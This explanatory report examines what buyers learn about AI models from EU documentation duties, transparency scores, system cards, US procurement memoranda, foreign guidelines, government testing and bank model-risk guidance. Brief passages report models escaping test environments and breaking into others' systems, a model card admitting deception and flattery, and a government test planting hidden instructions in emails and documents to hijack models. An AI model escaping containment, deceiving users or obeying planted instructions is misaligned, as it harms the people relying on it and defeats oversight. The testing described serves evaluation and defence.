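The form has no field for evaluation results or known failures, although the developer states how much testing data it had and how it obtained that data, and may mention evaluation code among the extra material. A developer could complete every field truthfully without revealing, for example, that its model invents a qualification in one of every twenty CV summaries.

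The employer could not answer any of its five questions about its CV-screening tool from an integrator's copy of the form. The form is useful for finding out what the model is, where it came from and how to connect it, but the buyer has to get evidence about the model's behaviour elsewhere.

The transparency chapter requires signatories to supply, on request, further information that an integrator needs to understand the model's "capabilities and limitations" and to comply with the AI Act. They must do so within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. This could be more useful to a careful integrator than the form itself, provided the questions are precise. "What error rate did you measure on CVs in Polish, with how many examples and by what method?" is harder to deflect than "Is the model accurate?" However, the commitment binds only developers that have signed, and it benefits integrators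 rather than deployers. Developers can also still protect trade secrets, and they don't have to run new tests to answer a question.

Whether such tests exist depends partly on the kind of model. The European Commission lists model evaluations among the duties of developers whose models pose systemic risk, and the Code covers the records of those evaluations in its safety and security chapter. Developers of smaller models have no equivalent duty, so an integrator that chooses one because it is cheap may have to do more of the testing itself.

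### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini in WSGR Data Advisor (2026), developers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, request that a developer withdraw a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if those fail.

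The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, infers from the requests that the Office now expects companies to have their documentation ready. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes two sets of questions. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, including developers that had not published the summary of training data that the AI Act requires or had ignored informal questions. Until then, many developers had published only a thin summary or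 none.

In October, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had reached the internet during testing and broken into other organisations' systems. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. In early December, a spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg had reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them in December or January.

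So far, the reported questions have been about security, copyright and incidents. It remains unclear how the AI Office would treat a developer that told an integrator too little. But integrators can now report developers through a dedicated channel, announced in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). According to the same announcement, the rules for most high-risk systems, including those used in recruitment, will not apply until 2 December 2027. Until then, the bank will find it harder to argue that it needs a developer's information to comply with them.

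### What developers make public

The best evidence of what developers disclose in practice is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have published since 2023. For the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 indicators. A company gets credit for an indicator if it discloses enough, even if the practice it discloses is poor. Of the indicators, 34 cover the resources that went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release; and 36 cover its use and effects. Seven companies wrote their own reports. The researchers compiled the other six, using an AI agent to find material they had missed and manually reviewing what it found.

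The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. The researchers suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

The average had been 58 in 2024, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has declined. The drop probably overstates the change. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team replaced many indicators and raised the standard for others. The team also added four companies, which scored between 14 and 32. Without them, the average would have been about 49. Still, some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but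 not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025.

Companies scored lowest on training data, the computing power used for training, how people use the models, and the models' effects. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero on basic information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Companies did relatively well on evaluations, but they often gave too little detail about their methods for outsiders to repeat a test. No company adequately disclosed *train-test overlap*, meaning how much of the material in a test had also been in the training data. Without that figure, a buyer can't tell how much a high score reflects ability rather than memory.

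A low score on the Index doesn't mean that a company has breached the AI Act, because the Index measures what companies tell the public and most of the information in the EU form is shared privately. An integrator in the EU might learn a model's approximate size even if the developer doesn't publish it. Signatories of the Code scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. That difference is weak evidence that the Code works, since companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

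Companies that sell mainly to businesses were much more open than the rest. They earned about five times as many points on average for disclosing the resources behind their models, possibly because business customers ask for this information. Offering a model for free download was a less reliable sign of openness. Developers that did so scored higher on average, but Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were all in the bottom half. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A buyer can test such a model extensively on its own machines and still not know exactly what data it was trained on.

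The edition is also a year old, and every model in it is out of date. Its scores for OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, are based on o3 and Claude 4. The scores are better evidence about a company's habits than about the models a buyer would choose today.

### A system card read against the form

The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, consists almost entirely of test results and judgements about risk, which the EU form lacks. Anthropic reports that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but judges, "with some uncertainty", that it cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. After incidents in security tests, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from the model's own behaviour from "very low" to "low". Results on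 Anthropic's standard safety tests were mixed compared with the previous model's. The card names an outside tester, METR, whose findings on automated AI research agreed with Anthropic's.

The card also explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, a detail that could be lost in a form with one line for the model's name. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is for vetted customers and has filters that allow more requests about biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable's filters will block some harmless requests. A pharmaceutical company would want to know that before building a product on Fable, but the EU form has no field for known limitations of this kind.

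A buyer still has to look beyond the cards for the rest. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable*, written for the earlier Fable 5, lists the cloud services that sell the model and suggests uses such as coding, agents and "enterprise workflows". These suggestions are advertising, but they would meet the form's requirement for a statement of intended uses. The cards provide less information about training. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the next card in the series. It has a single chapter that he calls "the usual model training summary", followed by separate chapters on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, safeguards and the safety of agents.

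The tests in Anthropic's system card are not chosen with a particular buyer in mind. Evidence about weapons helps Anthropic decide whether and how to release a model, but a law firm can learn almost nothing from it about how often the model will invent a termination clause. The card also covers bias, which gives an employer a starting point, but a general bias test can't replace one on job applications. System cards have no compulsory headings, so a buyer comparing two developers may find that each has reported on different things.

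### Trade secrets

Developers have a serious argument for withholding some details of how they train their models. Choosing and preparing training data is expensive, and a competitor that knew the data mixture, the sequence of training stages and the reasons behind them could avoid many failed experiments. Developers are particularly worried about integrators, because a company may build on several developers' models at once or be training one of its own. Developers can use contracts to penalize leaks, but a competitor would still know what it had learned.

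The Code's drafters accepted much of this argument. Under the Code, developers give precise figures to the AI Office, which has a legal duty of confidentiality, and ranges or nothing to everyone else. This protects developers fairly well and lets at least one outsider see the details, but it helps a buyer only if the AI Office checks them. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, civil society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament object that the strictest duties still rest on developers' own declarations, and urge the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

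Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* argues that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it. Scores on the Index range from 14 to 95, which would be unlikely if companies had to keep everything it covers secret to survive commercially. This argument is persuasive but limited, because IBM sells to businesses that value documentation and isn't competing to build the most capable model, so openness may harm it less than it would harm OpenAI or Google. Wan and colleagues themselves treat the downsides of transparency as an open question.

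The trade-secret argument is strongest for the exact composition of the training data and the details of the training method. It is weak for error rates and known failures, which describe what a model does rather than how to make one, and which Anthropic already publishes in part. A developer could report what share of a test's questions had appeared in the training data without naming any sources. It could also tell the bank that 2 per cent of its training text was in Polish, which would be enough for the bank to decide whether to test the system on Polish CVs first.

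## What governments ask before buying a model

A government agency can refuse to buy a model whose developer won't explain it. US federal agencies have had to use that power since 11 December 2025, when Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, sent them memorandum M-26-04. The memorandum covers every large language model an agency buys, whatever its intended use. Two memoranda from April 2025 also apply, M-25-21 on how agencies use AI and M-25-22 on how they buy it.

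### Two principles

Vought's memorandum carries out a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set two "Unbiased AI Principles". Under *truth-seeking*, a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under *ideological neutrality*, it must be a nonpartisan tool that does not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into the output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

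Checking compliance with these principles requires different kinds of evidence. A buyer can test truthfulness by asking questions whose answers it already knows. The rule for developers is about intent, and slanted answers do not prove that anyone slanted them on purpose. To judge intent, an agency needs to know how the developer trained and instructed the model.

How much each principle matters also depends on what the model is used for. Vought's example is a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, where truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality.

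### What the vendor has to supply

An agency inviting bids for a language model must request at least a model, system or data card, the acceptable use policy, user guidance, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles (a general inbox is enough). A large developer probably has all of these on its website already. The memorandum describes what cards often include but sets no minimum contents, and it accepts that few vendors produce all three types. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) warns that the requirement could become a formality met with generic answers. Its example is xAI, which released Grok 4 without a system card. The card xAI published later would apparently have satisfied the request, although it acknowledged deception, flattery of users and political bias without giving meaningful detail about what the company had done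 about them.

An agency may ask for more if its planned use calls for it, as Vought suggests it might for models that serve the public. It can ask what the developer did in training to make answers more factual, which standing instructions the model receives, which outputs the filters block and how testers have tried to provoke biased answers. It can also ask about any training done outside the United States and any changes made to comply with rules other than those of the federal government, including California's and the EU's.

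Governments also ask how the model was tested, what the results were, and what controls the customer will have, such as a setting that makes the model cite its sources. A vendor that did not develop the model may have to disclose any filters, instructions or fine-tuning it has added.

No threshold determines when an agency should make these further requests, so two agencies buying the same chatbot could end up with very different files. The requests should also stay close to the two principles, which limits their coverage. Of the employer's five questions about a CV-screening tool, only the one about invented qualifications falls clearly under either principle. A tool that rejects women more often than equally qualified men might count as biased, but the memorandum's example of a bias test concerns politics. Leaks of applicants' details, manipulation through hidden text and explanations for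 rejected candidates fall under neither principle.

Vought advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the values of a model's parameters. Most buyers lose little by following this advice, since nobody can determine a model's political slant by inspecting its weights. A leak of the weights would also give a competitor the whole product. But an agency that doesn't get the weights usually gives up the option of having a skilled evaluator run the model on the evaluator's own machines, where the vendor can't watch or change anything.

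The contract must identify the relevant requirements as *material* to eligibility and payment. This term helps the agency terminate for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Without it, the vendor could argue that a missing document was a minor breach.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. They should add the terms to existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and should do so before using an option to extend one. The memorandum expires after two years, on 11 December 2027, unless the budget office decides otherwise.

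### Resellers and open models

Agencies must also request information about models they buy through a reseller or as part of a larger software product. Because the developer may not cooperate with the intermediary, Vought lets agencies consider the supply chain when deciding how to apply the requirements. This is realistic, but it gives agencies a reason to accept little information from a reseller.

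An agency that relies on the exemption for free open-source licences should still check the model against the two principles and M-25-21. The exemption is less clear when a company runs an open model and sells access to it. The agency then has a contractor, but the contractor may know little about how the developer trained the model.

### High-impact uses, data and lock-in

The two older memoranda cover much of what M-26-04 omits. M-25-21 sets requirements for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety, or access to credit, housing and employment. An agency must test such a system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, ensure they can intervene, and give those affected a way to appeal. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in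 writing.

Whether an AI tool needs closer risk management depends heavily on the phrase "principal basis". According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the US government's personnel office considers that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category that needs it. That would be reasonable for a tool that checks whether a form is complete. It would be less so for a tool that ranks 400 applicants for an official who reads only the top 20 applications, because the ranking eliminates 380 people before the official makes the final choice. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, classes AI used in recruitment as high-risk.

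M-25-22 covers the terms of purchase. Vendors may not use an agency's non-public data to train their commercial products without its explicit consent. Agencies should also guard against *vendor lock-in*, where changing supplier becomes too costly, through contract terms such as those on moving data and models, transferring knowledge and making prices clear. Lock-in affects due diligence because a buyer that cannot switch supplier can do little about the problems it finds. Agencies should consider requiring new disclosures when a vendor adds AI features. The memorandum also favours American-made AI.

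### How the Energy Department applies the rules

The Energy Department's acquisition letter of 8 May 2026 brings the three memoranda together and begins with steps for the department's own staff. While planning a purchase, the contracting officer determines whether it involves AI and records the answer. If it does, the office that wants the system coordinates with the department's information and AI chiefs to complete an impact assessment before inviting bids. The assessment rates the impact as low, moderate or high and covers civil rights, privacy, cybersecurity, data quality, bias testing, explainability, human oversight and monitoring.

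If the rating is high, the department's chief AI officer must agree in writing before it can award the contract. Lawyers and, where relevant, a privacy officer must also review the contract, and the cybersecurity staff must approve it. Because lower ratings involve less paperwork, the office that wants the system has a reason to prefer them.

Next, the invitation to bid should state the intended use and its limits and set minimum levels of accuracy. It should also require vendors to provide a plan for testing and reducing bias, an account of where the data came from and a procedure for announcing updates. Because the department has already described the use, it can ask vendors specific questions, such as "What share of dates do you extract correctly from inspection reports?", instead of asking whether the model is reliable.

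The department's contract clause goes beyond M-26-04. The vendor must document known limitations and failure modes, including the subjects on which the model is less reliable, which the EU's documentation form has no field for. It must test for demographic bias as well as ideological bias, recheck compliance every year and give advance written notice of important changes. Its subcontractors must accept the same terms. If the vendor breaks them, it gets a set period to correct the problem at its own expense, after which the department can withhold payment, suspend functions or pursue termination.

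Much of the evidence still comes from the vendor, often as a summary and only on request. The letter mentions independent testing but does not specify who would do it. It applies only where AI is a predominant function of the purchase, so a language model inside a larger product might not be covered. For now, it also excludes the management and operating contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories, citing the difficulty of applying the policy to research.

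### The dispute over the principles

The administration's case starts with reliability. The executive order's best-known example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers, because its developer had put diversity ahead of accuracy. A citizen who asks a government chatbot a factual question should get a factual answer, and someone dealing with a benefits office cannot switch to a competitor with different politics. The rules are also lighter than the order's title suggests. As the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes, the memorandum prohibits no particular model and requires only that vendors explain how they built, trained and modified theirs. Although the order's best-known example is an image generator, the memorandum's firm requirements cover language models,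 and agencies buying image generators need only use it as a guide where practicable.

Hickok supports the aims but doubts that anyone can enforce them. She argues that language models reproduce patterns in their training data and cannot determine what is true. This overstates the problem with truth-seeking, because a buyer can measure how often a model answers correctly without knowing how it does so. Her objection is stronger against neutrality, because disputed political questions have no agreed answers, so whoever writes the test has to decide which answers are balanced.

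Hickok's evidence on enforcement is stronger. She and other campaigners told the budget office that xAI's Grok had produced Holocaust denial talking points and claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, but agencies kept expanding its use. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told senators that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh", but Hickok found in March 2026 that none had followed. Most of the large developers also already had federal contracts, which agencies have to amend only where practicable. xAI's contract ran for 18 months from September 2025, at 42 cents per agency.

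She also objects that complaints about bad outputs go to the vendor, which has an interest in playing them down. The memorandum partly addresses this by requiring each agency's own policy to include a process for its staff to report violations, but it does not assure the public of a similar process.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, spent much of 2026 drafting a standard AI clause. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the "unbiased AI principles" and to the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

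The GSA conceded much of this. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the version that took effect on 19 October mostly drops the term and no longer bans "partisan or ideological judgments". Vendors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model factual, accurate and open about uncertainty. In return, the government may run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and unsolicited ideological content, and can suspend the model at any time. This seems better for a buyer than the original wording, because testing gives the buyer evidence that a promise of neutrality doesn't.

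The GSA's clause is weaker on changes to the model. The vendor has seven days to report a change that materially worsens bias, safeguards or performance, whereas the Energy Department requires notice in advance. The clause also relies on the vendor to recognise that a change has made things worse.

Contractors need not apply the foreign-control requirements in the GSA's AI acquisitions clause to fully open models, whose developers release the architecture, weights, code and data. The exception does not cover models whose developers publish only the weights. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that some earlier commenters were relieved by the result but still worried about how it would work in practice.

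The Pentagon followed the order more closely. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes templates issued on 20 October that still refer to both principles. The office that needs the system selects the transparency requirements, and standard wording then specifies which documents bidders should send. Components can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. A company selling the same model to all three buyers may therefore make different promises about it to each.

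### Japan and Australia

Japan and Australia begin with how the buying agency plans to use the system. In May 2025, Japan's Digital Agency issued a guideline on procuring and using generative AI. Under the guideline, officials planning a system judge whether it may be high-risk by considering who will use it, what kind of work it will do, whether it will learn from confidential or personal data, and whether an official will check the output before anyone relies on it. Possible high-risk projects go through the ministry's chief AI officer to an expert advisory board. Separate check sheets list what the ministry should require of bidders and what it should include in the contract.

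Australian officials use an AI impact assessment tool from the Digital Transformation Agency. They describe the system's purpose and expected benefits, then rate the likelihood and severity of a list of possible harms. If every risk is low, the assessment can end there. Otherwise, they answer questions organized by Australia's AI ethics principles, followed by legal review and approval.

| Instrument | Who answers | What triggers fuller review | What it leaves out |
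|---|---|---|---|
| M-26-04 | Vendor | The agency's judgement of its planned use | Most risks beyond accuracy and political bias; national security systems |
| Energy Department letter | Office that wants the system, then vendor | A high-impact rating | Contracts for running the national laboratories; national security systems |
| Japan's 2025 guideline | Officials planning the system, then bidders | Users, type of work, data and human checking | Generators of images, audio or video alone; systems handling state secrets |
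| Australia's assessment tool | Officials responsible for the use | Any risk rated above low | Defence and intelligence agencies |

An agency that follows only M-26-04 can end up with a vendor's documents but no record of who might be harmed. The Australian tool requires officials to consider the people affected but doesn't require developers to disclose anything, so officials may have to rate the likelihood of an error without knowing the model's error rate. Japan's check sheets connect the two stages, because officials can put what they learn about the use into the tender. In Australia and Japan, as in the Energy Department, the people who want the project make the first judgement about its risk.

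### Testing a model directly

Governments can also test models themselves. The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) gives CAISI's new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The change followed a September 2026 White House order replacing the term "artificial intelligence".

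CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) examines an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI covered general capabilities and three areas in which Z.ai had published no results: cybersecurity skills, resistance to hijacking and safeguards against misuse. A buyer who had only asked for documents would therefore have learned nothing about those three areas.

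CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers, using the developer's recommended settings. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup. It then compared the model with others on nine capability tests, some public and at least one private.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions (public) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
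| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software (public) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language (private) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
| ExploitBench: building attacks on known software flaws (public) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% |

GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about 6 percentage points on the public software repair test, but by 36 on the private PortBench. One possible reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, but the two tests also involve different work, so the gap alone doesn't prove that this happened. Still, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Claude Opus 4.6 on a software test that could not have leaked into the training data, although Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability between those of the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

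CAISI combined the results using *item response theory*, a statistical method that estimates a model's ability from which tasks it solves and how hard they are. Each additional 400 points on the resulting scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so a model with an even chance of solving a task would have about a 91 per cent chance if it were 400 points stronger. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was roughly level with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released.

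The hijacking test is more relevant to an ordinary buyer. CAISI gave the model a simulated office and hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, as an applicant might hide text in a CV. It selected the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each model and situation, then tried those attacks on new cases. None succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated system to tailor attacks to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the closed American models.

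The model's safeguards against misuse were uneven. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but none of ten practical tasks that involved building an attack. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards altogether, so these results show only how easily someone could misuse this model through prompts.

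CAISI has an interest in the results of its tests. It belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, responded to its 2025 evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek by saying that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", as NIST reported. But the UK government's AISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks in its own cybersecurity tests, though closer to the older Opus 4.5 on longer ones. CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese models. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI found DeepSeek V4 more cost-efficient than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

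A bigger limitation for buyers is that CAISI did not assess GLM-5.2 for a particular purchase. The assessment did not include paired political prompts like those M-26-04 suggests, or any agency's own documents. CAISI also did not test the model on Z.ai's own service or those of other hosts, and it warns that results there may differ, especially on security. Mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, so results also depend on how the model is instructed.

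The GSA's USAi platform lets agency staff try several models before GSA customers decide what to buy, which could tie testing more closely to real purchases. MeriTalk reports that, under an agreement with the GSA, CAISI will choose and interpret benchmarks for the platform and carry out hands-on tests. Staff could then compare models on work like their own, although they would need to repeat the comparison often because new versions can appear soon after an assessment. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, about three weeks after the model's release. By 14 August, Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, according to NIST.

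## What banks and other companies ask about a model

Banks were checking models long before chatbots were available to them. A lender that relies on a faulty credit score can make thousands of bad loans before it notices, so American regulators expect someone independent to look for the faults. From 2011 to 2026, the main guidance on how to do this was SR 11-7, issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, traces the guidance to the financial crisis of 2008. Before the crisis, banks' models underestimated how many investments could go wrong together, and too few people could challenge them.

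### Validation under SR 11-7

SR 11-7 defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), a letter summarising the guidance, lists two main sources of risk, which are models that may be wrong and sound models that people may use for purposes they don't suit.

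A bank following SR 11-7 kept an inventory of the models it was using or developing and those it had recently retired. It documented them well enough for someone unfamiliar with them to understand how each worked and where it might fail. It then *validated* them, checking that each performed as expected for its business purpose. The validators were generally staff who had neither built nor used the model and had nothing to gain from passing it. The guidance called this scrutiny "effective challenge" and said it depended on incentives, competence and influence, so it was weak if managers could safely ignore the validators.

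Validation had three parts. For a credit-scoring model, the validators would read the design documents and judge whether the chosen variables made sense (*conceptual soundness*). Once the bank was using the model, they would check whether it still suited the bank's customers and whether anyone had begun using it for another purpose (*ongoing monitoring*). They would also compare its predictions with what borrowers actually did (*outcomes analysis*). If the model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 2 per cent chance of default, the bank would expect about 20 defaults. If 50 defaulted, it would probably have to adjust or replace the model. Banks had to review every model at least once a year, and the same standards applied to models they bought.

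### Validating someone else's language model

Each part of validation is harder with a foundation model. The design documents are mostly unavailable, and even the EU's documentation form doesn't give integrators the developer's reasons for its main training choices. Outcomes are also harder to judge. A borrower either defaults or doesn't, but a summary of a customer's complaint can be accurate in every sentence and still omit an important point.

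Testing on past cases, known as back-testing, requires data that was not used to develop the model. Suppose a bank uses a model released in 2026 to judge companies from their 2023 accounts. The model's training data may include later news about which of them failed, and the bank has no good way to check.

The model also changes when its developer updates it, and it can give different answers to the same input. The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial firms and trade associations, raised the second problem with the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities. In its consultation response, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the Institute argues that firms may be unable to show exactly how a model reached an answer, and that supervisors should rely more on testing, monitoring and strict limits on what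 a model may do. This proposal is realistic about current models. It would also suit the Institute's members, who would have less to explain, although a customer who is refused a loan will still want a reason.

The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) goes further and argues that standard validation techniques do not work on AI models at all, and that evaluations, the tests AI researchers use, suit them better. This seems too strong, because a bank that uses a language model to copy incomes from payslips can check the results against the payslips, which is outcomes analysis. The claim is more convincing for conceptual soundness, because the bank cannot learn from testing why a developer chose its training data.

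Banks also use *third-party risk management*, the oversight of outside suppliers. The Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* describes it as one of the two frameworks that have covered most of banks' AI. Here the difficulty is getting suppliers to answer. In the association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), bank trade groups urge regulators to consider how little bargaining power banks may have. They also want regulators to confirm that banks need not directly manage "Nth parties", their suppliers' suppliers. When a bank buys a product built on another company's model, the model's developer is an Nth party. The request is reasonable given what a small bank can do, but if regulators grant it, the bank will depend on the integrator to have examined the model.

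### SR 26-2 and what followed

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps validation and effective challenge but gives banks much more discretion and does not require a yearly review. Under the guidance, banks should match their effort to a model's *materiality*, which depends on how much business relies on the model and how important its purpose is. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices and breaches of the law.

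SR 26-2 has a short section on models from vendors. It says a bank may never receive the code, data or methods behind a vendor's model, but should still understand the model's design, development data and performance.

A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank's own risk management practices should determine the controls for these systems. Oddly, the guidance therefore covers an old statistical model whose every variable a bank can list, but not the language model it understands least. The exclusion may have removed less than it appears to, because SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance, covered only models with quantitative output. A language model that estimated the chance of default would have counted, but one that drafted letters to customers probably would not. For methods outside its definition, SR 11-7 recommended only "a rigorous control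 process".

According to the American Banker article, the American Bankers Association welcomed the change, saying it made room for responsible innovation. The article agrees that SR 11-7 was a poor fit for language models, but objects that the regulators removed it without replacing it. It predicted that examiners would still ask banks how they test such systems and who challenges the results. Examiners have since raised AI governance, vendor risk and kill switches in routine examinations, as Tolomia (2026) reported in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*.

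Regulators have since begun to fill the gap. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), its bulletin announcing SR 26-2, the OCC promised a public request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. In September, the umbrella group for state bank regulators published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The same month, attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies that had left agentic AI out of their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

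The most detailed federal text so far is the OCC's *Super Intelligence*, a framework for its examiners dated 4 November 2026. The title follows the White House order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence". The framework mainly concerns generative and agentic systems, and the OCC wants examiners to concentrate on what would happen if a particular use went wrong. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can make payments could be a greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

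Under this approach, a bank might write down what a system is for, which data it can reach, what actions it can take and when a person must step in. It might then classify the use by factors such as the consequences of a wrong decision, whether anyone can reverse it, and how much the system does without approval. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework creates no requirements for banks. They can use it to anticipate what an examiner may ask.

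### Four adoption stages and 230 control objectives

The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which the US Treasury released on 19 February 2026 and the Cyber Risk Institute publishes, begins with the whole firm. It is not binding, and more than 100 financial institutions and government agencies contributed to it, according to ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026). Its references include SR 11-7, which regulators replaced eight weeks after the framework's release.

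KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026), by contributors to the framework, describes the framework's four parts: a questionnaire, a matrix of risks and controls, a guidebook and a reference guide to evidence. The matrix adds 230 control objectives to the four functions of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, with 81 under Govern, 47 under Map, 59 under Measure and 43 under Manage. One Govern objective is for the firm to identify the laws, contracts and other obligations that apply to its AI, build them into its procedures and keep checking that it complies.

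A firm starts with the questionnaire, which covers six areas: business impact, governance, AI deployment, use of outside suppliers' AI, goals, and data sensitivity. In each area, the firm compares its practice with a set of statements. The result is one of four adoption stages.

| Stage | What the firm's AI does | Control objectives that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Plays no part in critical functions or business decisions | 21 |
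| Minimal | Handles non-critical tasks, faces no customers and uses no sensitive data | More than 21 |
| Evolving | Influences some outcomes, but not critical decisions | More than at Minimal |
| Embedded | Works across the firm and makes autonomous decisions with sensitive data | All 230 |

The stages are cumulative, as FTI Consulting's *Banking’s AI Rulebook* explains, so a firm that moves up keeps its earlier controls and adds more.

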